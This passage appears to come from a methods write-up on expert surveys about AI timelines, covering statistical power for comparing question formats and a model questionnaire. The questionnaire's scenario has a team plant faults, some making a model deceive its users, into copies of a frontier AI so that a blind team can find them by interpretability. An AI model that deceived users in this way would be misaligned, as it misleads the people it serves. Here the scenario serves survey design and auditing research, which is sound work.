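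| The same, with answers spread as for FAOL | 41 |
| The same as the first row, comparing only the shares who put the 50% date within 20 years | 50 |
| Dates 1.4 times as far away | 125 |
| Dates 1.25 times as far away | 284 |
| A doubling under one wording and no change under another | 59 in each of four versions |

The third row is more realistic than the first because many people in the fixed-years format give less than a 50% chance even for the last year on the form. Analysts know only that these people's 50% dates are more than 20 years away. The same comparison can include people who answer "never", even though they give no date to take a logarithm of.

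A survey with 30 respondents per version could detect that one format doubles the time until the predicted dates, but it would estimate the size of the effect very imprecisely. If it found a ratio of 2, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.2. With 300 respondents per version, the interval would run from 1.7 to 2.3. Getting those 600 answers would take 4,000 invitations at the 15% response rate of ESPAI's 2023 round.

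There may not be enough alignment specialists for that. AE Studio's survey reached about 125 alignment researchers. If a survey split that many people between two formats, it could at best reliably detect a ratio of about 1.6 or more between them. It could still vary the wording and order of questions, but it could not reliably show whether the format matters more under one wording than another.

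### A model questionnaire

This questionnaire applies the remedies to an invented interpretability milestone. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to version A or B of question 3 and separately places question 6 either at the end or before question 2. Analysts compare the formats using the answers respondents gave before seeing their curves. A respondent who gives an 80% chance that a team will ever pass, and 12 years for the 50% point in question 3, might see a curve that crosses 50% after about 17 years.

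Everyone first reads the same description:

> A test team takes 100 copies of one of the ten most capable AI models in the world at the time. It trains one serious fault into each of 50 copies and leaves the other 50 unchanged. Ten of the faults make the model deceive its users. A second team, which does not know which copies are faulty, tries to identify the faults using only evidence from inside the models. It passes if it identifies at least 40, including at least eight of the ten that cause deception, and reports faults in no more than five unchanged copies. People, AI systems or both may do the work. Assume somebody runs a test like this every year.

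1. A team identifies 42 faults, including five of those that cause deception, and reports no faults in unchanged copies. Does it pass? (The answer is no. Anyone who answers yes sees the description again.)
2. What is the chance that a team will ever pass?
3. Now assume that a team will pass at some point.
   - Version A: What is the chance that the first pass comes within 10, 20 and 50 years? (A random half of this group sees 5, 15 and 40 years instead.)
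   - Version B: In how many years will the chance that a team has passed reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
4. This curve combines your answers to questions 2 and 3. It shows your chance of a pass within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the year in which it reaches 50%, if it ever does. Would you like to change any of your answers?
5. Who did you assume would do most of the research needed to pass: people, AI systems, or both about equally? You can also answer that you didn't think about it.
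6. When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? (Respondents first give the chance that this will ever happen, then answer in the same format as in question 3.)
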